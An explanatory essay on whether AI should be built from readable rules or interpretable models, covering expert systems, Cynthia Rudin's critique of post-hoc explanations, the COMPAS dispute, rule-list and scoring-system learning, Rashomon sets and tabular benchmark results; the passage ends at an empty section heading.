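# Should AI be designed again? Interpretable models, hybrid systems and verified code as routes to controllable AI

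## What is the difference between a designed and a trained AI system?

In a *designed system*, people write the rules or steps that the program follows, and other people can read them. In a *learned system*, people write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, are mostly learned, and nobody can read the numbers inside one and tell what it will do in a new situation. Several researchers have concluded that people can keep such systems under control only by returning, wholly or partly, to components that humans can read. Their proposals differ a good deal, and to compare them it helps to know what a reader can learn from a written rule but not from a trained network.

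### One loan, decided twice

Suppose a bank wants a computer to decide on personal loans. A loan officer writes the policy as five rules, and the program works down the list until one of them applies:

1. If the applicant is under 18, refuse.
2. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
3. If monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income, refuse.
4. If the applicant started the current job less than six months ago and has no guarantor, pass the case to a loan officer.
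5. Otherwise, grant the loan.

A reader can use this list to work out what the program will decide and why. The program will refuse a 30-year-old with a clean record and debts at 43% of income because of the debt rule. If the bank raises the debt limit to 45%, outcomes will change only for applicants with debts between 40% and 45% of income who pass the rules on age and missed payments. The bank also knows, without testing any cases, that the program will never approve a minor whose age was entered correctly, because the age rule comes first and no later rule can override it. The list gives no reason for the 40% limit. The officer may have copied it from a predecessor, and borrowers at 43% may repay well.

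Now suppose the bank also has records of 50,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and uses them to train a neural network. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. This one takes in five numbers about the applicant: age, missed payments, debt as a share of income, months in the job, and 1 if there is a guarantor or 0 if not. These inputs go to 100 middle units. Each unit multiplies the five inputs by its own five weights, adds the products and its own constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final unit takes a weighted sum of the 100 results, adds another constant, and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bank treats p as the chance of repayment and grants the loan if p is above, say, 0.85. The network has 701 weights and constants in total, all of them adjustable,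 and they start out random.

The training program goes through the records and measures the network's error on each. A common measure is −ln(p) if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the network's probability of repayment. The error is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. If it gave a 0.9 chance of repayment to a borrower who defaulted, the error is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the error for each of the 701 numbers, which is how fast the error would rise if that number rose a little. For a weight leading from a middle unit to the final one, the slope is (p − y) times the middle unit's output, where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. If the middle unit's output was 2 in this example, the slope is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and with a step size of 0.01 the program lowers that weight by 0.018. It adjusts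 all the other numbers against their slopes in the same way, then goes on to the next record. This method is called *gradient descent*, and after many passes through the records the average error has usually fallen a long way.

A person can inspect all 701 numbers and do the arithmetic for one applicant by hand. But the weight of −0.37 between the debt figure and middle unit 58 can't be read on its own as a rule about lending, because its effect depends on the other 700 numbers. If the records contain no minors, training had no examples of them to fit, so whether the network would ever grant a minor a loan depends on what the arithmetic gives outside the range of the data. The network also has no explicit debt limit that an engineer could edit. The engineer can retrain it on different records, but that may change all 701 numbers, so the engineer then has to test whether other decisions have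 changed too.

In exchange, the bank gets a policy that reflects what borrowers did. The network may learn that a debt share of 43% is harmless for someone who has spent twelve years in the same job, a combination the loan officer never considered. But a model that fits the data may still not serve its purpose. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

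Alan Turing anticipated this contrast. Turing (1950) proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child, and noted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim was to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if they describe everything it does, and answered that the basic rules stay fixed while lesser, temporary ones change. A learned system still contains plenty of design. In the bank's case, people wrote the training procedure, the layout of the network and the 0.85 cut-off, all of which can be read, but nobody wrote the part that separates good borrowers from bad ones.

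### Expert systems and the trouble with getting rules

Programs built from written rules are called *symbolic AI*. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* explains that they rely on formal rules and an encoding of the logical relationships between concepts. The best-known examples are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field. One of these, Stanford University's MYCIN, gave advice on bacterial infections.

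MYCIN's builders kept the medical knowledge separate from the code that used it. They had learned the value of this from DENDRAL, an earlier program for chemists. The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* describes how DENDRAL at first held the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, which a programmer had to change whenever a new element came up. In MYCIN, each rule was a separate item that a person could write in something close to English. One rule was roughly that if the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod that came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompted for a degree of certainty from 1 to 10 (the user typed 9), translated the rule into its internal code, and printed it back in English for approval.

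Finding out what the rules were was harder than typing them in. This job fell to the *knowledge engineer*, who acted as a go-between for the expert and the system. The engineer entered the rules that the expert proposed, ran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until another fault turned up, and the process repeated. The engineer knew far less about infections than the physician did, and the vocabulary that a physician uses with a novice is probably too limited for hard cases. Nobody could write down all the required knowledge at once either, so the system had to grow through small corrections. MYCIN's builders considered the slowness of this process one of the key problems in building an expert system. *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore's account of two systems built with MYCIN's machinery, called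 it a "well-known and crucial bottleneck".

Learning from data makes the interview unnecessary, given enough data and computing power. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues that when memory and processors were scarce, programs had to work with a drastically simplified picture of the world and use explicit reasoning to make up for what it left out. Cheaper computing allowed much richer pictures, fitted to data, which reduced the need for explicit reasoning. This is a conceptual argument, not a measured result, but it fits the rise of the language model. A language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text so far. Developers usually train it further, with human ratings and other rewards,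 so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks. Such models have billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, compared with 701 in the loan network.

### What control consists of

*Controllability* is the ability to predict what a system will do, find why it failed, change one behaviour without disturbing others, and guarantee limits on what it does. A bank using the five loan rules can do all four after a minute's reading. Much of this comes from there being only five rules, not from the fact that people wrote them. Lipton suggests a strict test of transparency, in which a person must be able to step through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. He finds that no kind of model is transparent by nature under this test, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

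As a designed system grows, it soon becomes hard to predict. People may have written every line of a million-rule program and be able to read any of them, but nobody could say in advance what the whole program will do with most inputs. Turing thought it a fallacy to suppose that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from the replies already given. This example is more about testing than reading, because the challenger sees only the replies, not the program. Rules also run into cases their authors did not imagine. Turing's example is a traffic signal that shows red and green together. The loan rules have a similar gap, because the debt rule divides by monthly income and a retired applicant living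 on savings may have none.

The claim that failures are easier to trace in a designed system holds up much better. A rule-based program can list the rules it applied, and MYCIN had an explanation facility so that experts could follow faulty reasoning well enough to correct it. But such a list can mislead. Decision trees express rules as branching questions, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a finding by Izza and colleagues that the path to a decision can contain any number of conditions that the decision did not need. For example, a tree might start with time in the job and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with debts above 40%. The path for a refused newcomer would include the short time in the job, even though it made no difference.

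MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could change one behaviour by adding a rule, without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules before they could assign a certainty to a new one, and sometimes needed to know how the program would use it. XCON, a much larger expert system, checked customers' computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and planned where the parts went in the cabinets. Polit, who worked at DEC, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules and later grew to 2,500, and judges maintenance to be probably the largest cost of an expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about sixty changed rules a week, in a set with 19 million possible pairs of rules, although most pairs would never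 interact. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new language. Wright (1993) names the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the system's most serious drawback. Some of that effort was due to changes in DEC's products rather than the use of rules. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and a learned system would also have needed fresh data to keep up.

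Written rules make some guarantees easier to get than others. Their meaning is exact, so a program can run some checks on them that would be too tedious for a person. The tools that grew out of MYCIN compared each new rule with the existing rules on the same subject and reported contradictions and redundancies. Such a check shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that they are medically correct. A broader guarantee requires a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the program must never do, and a proof that the program satisfies it. Written rules make it possible to attempt such a proof, but for a large program it may be a great deal of work.

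### From written rules to readable networks

Being designed and being readable are separate properties, and proposals for more controllable AI combine them in different proportions. In the most fully designed systems, people write everything. The five loan rules are a very small example. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge begun in 1984, is a very large one, and according to Scientific American it now holds more than 25 million axioms.

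*Inherently interpretable models* are one step away from fully designed systems. A learning procedure chooses their content, but only within a form that people can follow, such as a short scorecard. Lenders have long used such models. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as the number of late payments, and that it gave interpretability as a reason. This predictability also let borrowers raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants inherently interpretable models used wherever the stakes are high.

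*Neurosymbolic*, or hybrid, systems split a task between a neural network and explicit rules or code. A bank might let a neural network read scanned payslips and leave the decision to the written rules. If the network misread an income, the rules would be applied correctly to the wrong figure. Program-Aided Language models split the work in a similar way. A language model turns a problem stated in words into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the language model puts the result back into words. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is among the most vocal advocates of hybrids.

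The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose training a neural network to find a method, then replacing the network with ordinary code. Researchers, or other AI systems, would extract the algorithm that the network carries out and rewrite it as code, so that a machine can check proofs about it. In the bank example, the lending policy would still come from the 50,000 records, but a program that people can read would decide on the loans.

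The least designed option still uses a trained network, but engineers change how they build or train it so that its internal parts represent things a person can name. Middle unit 58 might then respond only to recent missed payments. Engineers constrain the form of the network's solution but don't write the lending rules themselves.

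## Why does Cynthia Rudin reject explained black boxes?

A bank that has to tell refused applicants why can keep its 701-number loan network and add an explanation afterwards. It runs the network on thousands of applicants, records the decisions, and fits a short list of rules to them. This list is a *post-hoc explanation*, a second model that accounts for the output of the first. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop relying on such explanations and train a readable model from the start wherever a wrong decision can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

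### What can go wrong with an explanation

If the bank's list of rules matched the network for every possible applicant, the bank could delete the network and decide by the list. So if the bank still needs the network, the list must be wrong about somebody. As Rudin points out, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She concludes that nobody can trust the explanations, or the black box behind them.

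That last step is a little hasty, because the bank can run both models on every applicant, find the 100 cases in which the list and the network disagree, and withhold the explanation there. Those applicants get no explanation, but they aren't misled. The 900 cases in which the models agree are more worrying, because two models can reach the same decision from different facts.

Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal record but not race. But age and record are correlated with race in the data sets she has used, so a second model could approximate the first fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest for Black defendants. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the court's model took race as an input.

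Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into risk scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica fitted a weighted formula to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a large weight even after the formula accounted for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score.

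Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula COMPAS actually uses. The guide for COMPAS users gives an equation in which risk falls in a straight line with age. But the lowest raw scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no earlier record, followed a bent line. The general score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age bands, which fit this curve badly, especially among the young. Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. They took this to mean that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and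 criminal history.

Their reconstruction is also a model that outsiders fitted to a black box, and it has the same weakness. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they admit that only the designers of COMPAS could check their hypotheses. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, objected that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that the tests for age had always left in a related input, age at first arrest. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reply that it is odd to call an equation an informal description, and that they found no dependence on age at first arrest.

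For its best-known finding, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what happened over the next two years. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. This finding doesn't depend on a guess about the formula, and it could hold even if the formula doesn't use race. *Response to ProPublica*, published by Northpointe under its trading name, equivant, rejects the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies the company's charge that the reporters ignored the different rates of reoffending in the two groups. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The dispute over bias remains open,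 but it doesn't affect Rudin's narrower point that a formula can predict the scores well without establishing what COMPAS computes.

Explanations of image classifiers can fail more simply, by leaving out nearly everything. A *saliency map* shades the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's answer. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the answer "husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because such maps tend to pick out edges whatever the answer. A map may usefully show that the network ignored part of the picture, but it doesn't show what the network did with the rest. Researchers often print only the map for the correct answer, so readers can't see that a wrong answer would have looked just as well supported.

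A judge may also have information that the model doesn't use. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. Even a judge who does can't tell how far a brutal assault or a place on a drug treatment programme should move a score of 6 without knowing how much age and past arrests already contribute to the score. With a published table of points, the judge could weigh the extra fact on the same scale as the others.

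### COMPAS against three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, used ProPublica's Florida records to train a readable alternative. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
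2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Under this list, a 22-year-old with one prior offence gets a prediction of no arrest, and a second prior offence would change the prediction to arrest. Rudin compares these three rules and their default with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and reports that the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data. The comparison covers one county, and its data have problems. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, which is what the rules predict. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn more generally against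 using such data as a benchmark without regard to how criminal justice works.

The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Many people would object to that, and Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list. They value it because a critic can see what it computes and object, which a defendant with a COMPAS score can't do.

Long questionnaires also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. In slides for a talk, Rudin (2021) describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If a clerk mistypes 1% of answers, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 answers has no errors is 0.99^130, or about 27%. So about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. With the three facts that the CORELS rules need, about 3% would.

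The figure of 130 is probably too high for a single risk score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the COMPAS risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items that critics count assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them. By the same calculation, about 23% of forms would contain an error with 26 answers, and about 6% with six. Equivant's response doesn't list the six inputs. There may well be fewer inputs to the final formula than answers to type, because the equation in the company's guide combines two ages with three subscales, each of which summarises several answers.

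Data-entry errors can still happen with a short form. In California, someone entered a defendant's record wrongly into a very simple scoring system, the court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. But when the formula is short and public, the defendant, the lawyer or the judge can redo the calculation.

The COMPAS example is a good argument against secret formulas in court, but the saliency maps and the argument about fidelity are better evidence that explanations of complicated models mislead. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, without machine learning. Rudin says its documentation suggests it would count as an interpretable model if Northpointe, the company behind it, published it. It is opaque because it is secret. Northpointe points out that the agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its logic, but the people it scores do not.

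### How a computer finds a short list of rules

The CORELS list looks like something an experienced clerk might have jotted down, but nobody wrote it. Angelino and colleagues chose the form of the model and the conditions it could use, and a program then looked for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule, which people set in advance. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. For example, if a list of three rules gets 340 of 1,000 training cases wrong, its value is 0.340 + 0.030 = 0.370. If a fourth rule reduces the errors to 334, the value rises to 0.334 + 0.040 = 0.374, so the shorter list is better. If the fourth rule reduces them to 325, the value falls to 0.325 + 0.040 = 0.365, so the rule is worth adding. A higher λ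 gives shorter lists that fit the data less closely.

Finding the best list of rules is hard because there are so many possible lists. Order matters, since the first rule that applies decides the case. With 100 possible conditions, there are 970,200 ordered lists of three, about 9 billion lists of five, and about 6 × 10^19 lists of ten. Older programs avoided this problem by greedily adding the condition that helped most at each step, without going back to look for a better combination. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Users also can't tell whether a poor result comes from the greedy search or from the decision to use rules.

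CORELS avoids checking every list individually by ruling out large groups at once. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.370, and two particular opening rules already get 355 of the 1,000 cases wrong. No later rule can correct those errors, so every list that starts with these two rules has a value of at least 0.355 + 0.020 = 0.375, and the program drops them all. With 100 conditions, that removes 9,506 four-rule lists and many more longer ones.

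The program uses two other shortcuts. When λ is 0.01, a rule must correct at least 10 errors in the 1,000 cases to offset its penalty, so the program can skip any rule that applies to fewer than 10 cases. And if two unfinished lists cover the same people, perhaps because they contain the same rules in a different order, the program keeps only the more accurate one. Angelino and colleagues found that they could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this second shortcut.

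When no lists remain, the program can certify that the best one it found is the best there is. On the data sets tested, CORELS usually found the winning list in seconds and took up to about 10 minutes to prove that nothing better existed. The proof covers only the training records, the conditions that people supplied and the λ they chose, so it guarantees nothing about next year's defendants. But if the best list is too inaccurate, its users know that a better search won't find a short list of those conditions that is accurate enough.

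Hospitals and parole boards have long used another readable form, the *scoring system*, in which each fact about a person adds or subtracts a few points. Ernest Burgess's parole score of 1928 gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. A program called RiskSLIM learns the points from data. It uses the same kind of error measure as the loan network, adds a penalty of λ for each fact with nonzero points, and allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10. The whole-number limit makes a fairly ordinary fitting problem much harder, because each fact has 21 possible values and 20 facts allow about 3 × 10^26 combinations.

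Rounding off the weights of an ordinary model is quicker, but tends to give inaccurate scores, partly because a weight of 0.4 becomes zero, and several small weights that mattered together can all vanish. RiskSLIM searches whole-number weights directly, discarding regions that can't contain the best answer, and can handle a moderate number of facts in a few minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, dropping and rounding items by hand before RiskSLIM helped him finish a scoring system. A RiskSLIM model for predicting arrest within three years of release has five terms, each worth plus or minus one point.

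Although a program learned the CORELS list, anyone can read it, unlike COMPAS, which people designed. But somebody still has to choose sensible conditions for the program to work with. Rudin admits that this takes expertise and that many organisations lack analysts who can do it.

### Can an incomplete explanation still be useful?

The main reply to Rudin is that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A doctor doesn't describe every chemical reaction when she tells a patient why he has a fever. Rudin partly agrees. She says many so-called explanations are useful summaries of how a model's predictions vary with its inputs, and she would prefer people to call them summaries or trends.

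One of Rudin's own examples shows how useful explanations of black boxes can be. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest x-rays, and noticed that it was responding to the word "portable" in the image, which describes the x-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin grants that even an explained black box would have revealed this. An engineer looking for faults needs only a hint that something is odd, because the engineer will then test it, for instance by covering up the word, and a wrong hint wastes little time.

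Summaries can also be enough for an outside check on fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who commented on the COMPAS work, pointed to studies of health insurance and face analysis software in which very simple statistics exposed unfair treatment. ProPublica's error rates are the same kind of evidence. Rudin and colleagues answer that courts need readable models for other reasons too, such as catching typing errors and letting a judge bring in outside facts. They seem right, but their answer concedes that people can learn something important about a black box without seeing how it works.

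A refused applicant needs something more specific than a trend. One proposal is the *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." Rudin's argument about fidelity doesn't apply here, because the bank can run its network on the altered application and see whether the answer changes. Rudin objects instead that several such statements may be true at once. Perhaps the applicant would also have qualified with a job paying $500 more a week. The bank doesn't know which change would be easier for her, and she may not know either until she has tried. A bank with readable rules doesn't know her circumstances any better, but it can show her all the rules and let her choose, whereas a bank using the network shows her only the changes it has picked.

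An explanation can also be both short and faithful if the model has the right form. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a set of conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades", or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The full model might contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank has to show a refused applicant only one that she meets, because that condition was enough by itself to refuse her. She may meet others, so correcting that one won't always get her the loan.

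## Are interpretable models as accurate, and do people use them better?

Rudin's advice would have a serious drawback if readable models made more mistakes. The statistician Leo Breiman thought in 2001 that they did, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, are more accurate, but each one combines the answers of many trees, and nobody can read it as a whole. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman was wrong about most problems with noisy outcomes, and that another observation in his 2001 paper shows why.

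### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Breiman had noticed that very different formulas often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* makes the idea exact. Take a class F of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels of questions, and a loss L(f), such as the share of cases that model f gets wrong. If L* is the lowest loss of any model in F, the Rashomon set is

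R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}.

With ε = 0.02, the set contains every model that makes at most two more mistakes per 100 cases than the best one.

Noisy outcomes make this set larger. Suppose lending rules A and B disagree about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and A is the best rule available. If the applicants' records fully determine who will repay, and A is right about all 100, B's error rate is 10 percentage points higher, which puts it outside the set. But one of two applicants with identical records may fall ill and not repay. If A is right about only 55 of the 100, B is right about the other 45. B then makes only 10 more mistakes than A, a gap of one percentage point, so it is in the set. That gap could also easily be luck, since B would come out ahead about 13% of the time if the bank tried both rules on another 1,000 applicants like these.

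Rudin adds that when outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to do worse on new cases, so modellers restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

A large set doesn't have to contain a simple model, but there is a reason to expect one. Imagine a good model as a wiggly curve. If the set is large enough to contain everything within a certain distance of that curve, it also contains smoother curves nearby, some of which may have much simpler formulas. This argument only works if simple models can come close to complicated ones. It would fail if repayment depended on whether an applicant met an odd or an even number of 20 conditions, since a rule that left out one condition might do no better than guessing, but lending is unlikely to work like that. Rudin doesn't extend the argument to recognising objects in photographs, where the outcome is hardly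 noisy (a picture of a chair always contains a chair) and large neural networks dominate.

Finding the whole set takes a lot of computation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees with four levels and only 20 yes-or-no conditions. Earlier programs could find the exact set for small problems, but the time and memory they needed grew exponentially with the number of levels allowed. The PRAXIS algorithm finds most of the set much faster. Like CORELS, it scores a model by its mistakes plus a penalty for size, which here is a penalty for each *leaf*, a point where the questions stop and the tree gives its answer.

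For example, suppose the penalty is 10 per leaf, and a good tree for 1,000 applicants has five leaves and makes 300 mistakes, for a score of 350. If the bank accepts scores up to 3% worse, its limit is 360.5, so a four-leaf tree with 320 mistakes, which scores 360, qualifies. PRAXIS tries each condition as the opening question, which splits the applicants into two groups, and uses a quick method to build a tree for each group. If the two trees' scores add up to 355, PRAXIS keeps that opening question and repeats the process inside each group. If they add up to 375, it drops every tree that opens that way. This can discard trees that belong in the set, because the quick method may have missed a better tree for one of the groups. Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS still regularly recovers almost all of the set. They also prove that its running time grows in proportion to the number of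 trees in the set, with a polynomial amount of work for each.

A bank with such a list can add requirements it didn't think of beforehand. If a manager objects to the use of age, a program can pick the most accurate tree that leaves it out. But the new tree may also treat other applicants differently. Rules A and B, for example, had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed about one applicant in ten. If both trees are short, the bank can at least work out exactly which kinds of applicant the switch affects.

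### How large is the gap on ordinary tables of data?

In a published comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. Adjusting the score for various groups of borrowers did not help. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm and cites later experiments on newer FICO data that also found no loss of accuracy. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on one of her talks, describes a public contest to build black boxes with explanations attached. Her group's scoring systems, which fit on a single slide, performed as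 well as the black boxes.

To learn what is normal, we need results from more than credit data. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier research by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. For yes-or-no outcomes, they measure accuracy by *AUC*, which in the bank's case is the chance that a model gives a random borrower who repaid a higher score than a random borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. They then rate the models as chess players are rated, treating each data set as a match. A model rated 400 points above another should win ten matches against it for every loss.

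The leading readable model in this ranking is the *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM. For each input, such as age or debt, it learns a curve that shows how many points each value adds. It also learns tables for some pairs of inputs, then adds up all the points. The main alternatives are *boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The ranking also includes *tabular foundation models* such as TabPFN, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A bank would give TabPFN its past loans and a new application, and the network would predict the outcome without further training.

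The table below shows part of the ranking as of October 2026, from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column compares each method with the best one on each data set and gives how much lower the best one's error was, on average.

| Method | Form | Rating | Error reduction with best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained neural network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
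| EBM | curves and tables | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest (default settings) | many trees combined | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | one weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The figures for LightGBM, the EBM and the linear model are for the strongest version of each, which combines several tuned copies. Cheng and colleagues work for a company with its own model in the ranking, but their figures for rival methods look sound. For instance, they report 1,389 for a tuned version of CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, which is close to the 1,382 reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on that network.

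By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97%. Pretrained networks now lead on ordinary tables by a wide margin. This counts against the strongest version of Rudin's claim, that neural networks haven't made real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". She could answer that some of the 51 data sets probably have little noise, and the ranking doesn't separate those from the rest.

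However, a model can win nearly every comparison by only a small margin, and the margins do seem small on yes-or-no outcomes. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for the EBM on 24 real data sets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN, a pretrained network, and 0.828 for XGBoost, a third boosted-tree program, on 49 data sets. So a bank that now uses boosted trees could probably switch to an EBM and lose very little accuracy, but the gap between an EBM and a pretrained network is likely to be larger.

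Readable models do worse at regression, where the task is to predict an amount such as a price, than at classification. The ratings put LightGBM ahead of the EBM on about 66% of TabArena's classification tasks but 89% of its 13 regression tasks. Rudin's main examples, such as loan defaults and new arrests, are all classification tasks, where the gap is smaller. The poor results of linear models also support her diagnosis of Breiman's mistake. He mostly had linear models and greedily built trees in mind when he wrote about simple models, and a linear model can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off.

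An EBM is much longer than CORELS's three rules, and TabArena doesn't include any single short trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tests such trees on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The EBM had a slight advantage, but its scores overlapped heavily with those of optimised sparse trees and most other readable models. The study didn't include a black box for comparison. Krishnamoorthy did include one, and found that a new type of compact model came within 1.4 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) of tuned boosted trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts. That average covers 40 data sets, but he constructed 16 of them to test the kind of pattern his method looks for. The evidence for very short models is therefore encouraging but more limited than the evidence for EBMs.

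### A simpler model for mammograms

Images are a harder test, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Mirai is a neural network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. Rudin's group found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that comparison alone. AsymMirai keeps the early part of Mirai's network, which turns each image into a grid of learned features. It then finds where the two breasts differ most and bases the risk score on that difference. A radiologist can look at the place it picked.

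*Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026) describes AsymMirai's performance as near the state of the art. In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues reported in *Radiology* that its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. This is a real loss in screening, because out of every 100 pairs of one woman who will develop cancer and one who won't, AsymMirai would rank about five more pairs the wrong way round than Mirai. AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable. It shows where the breasts differ and by how much, but a neural network still determines what counts as a difference. It may have been worth more as a discovery about Mirai than as a replacement for it, since it showed that one familiar kind of sign, asymmetry between the breasts, accounts for much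 of what Mirai had learned.

### What do people do with a readable model?

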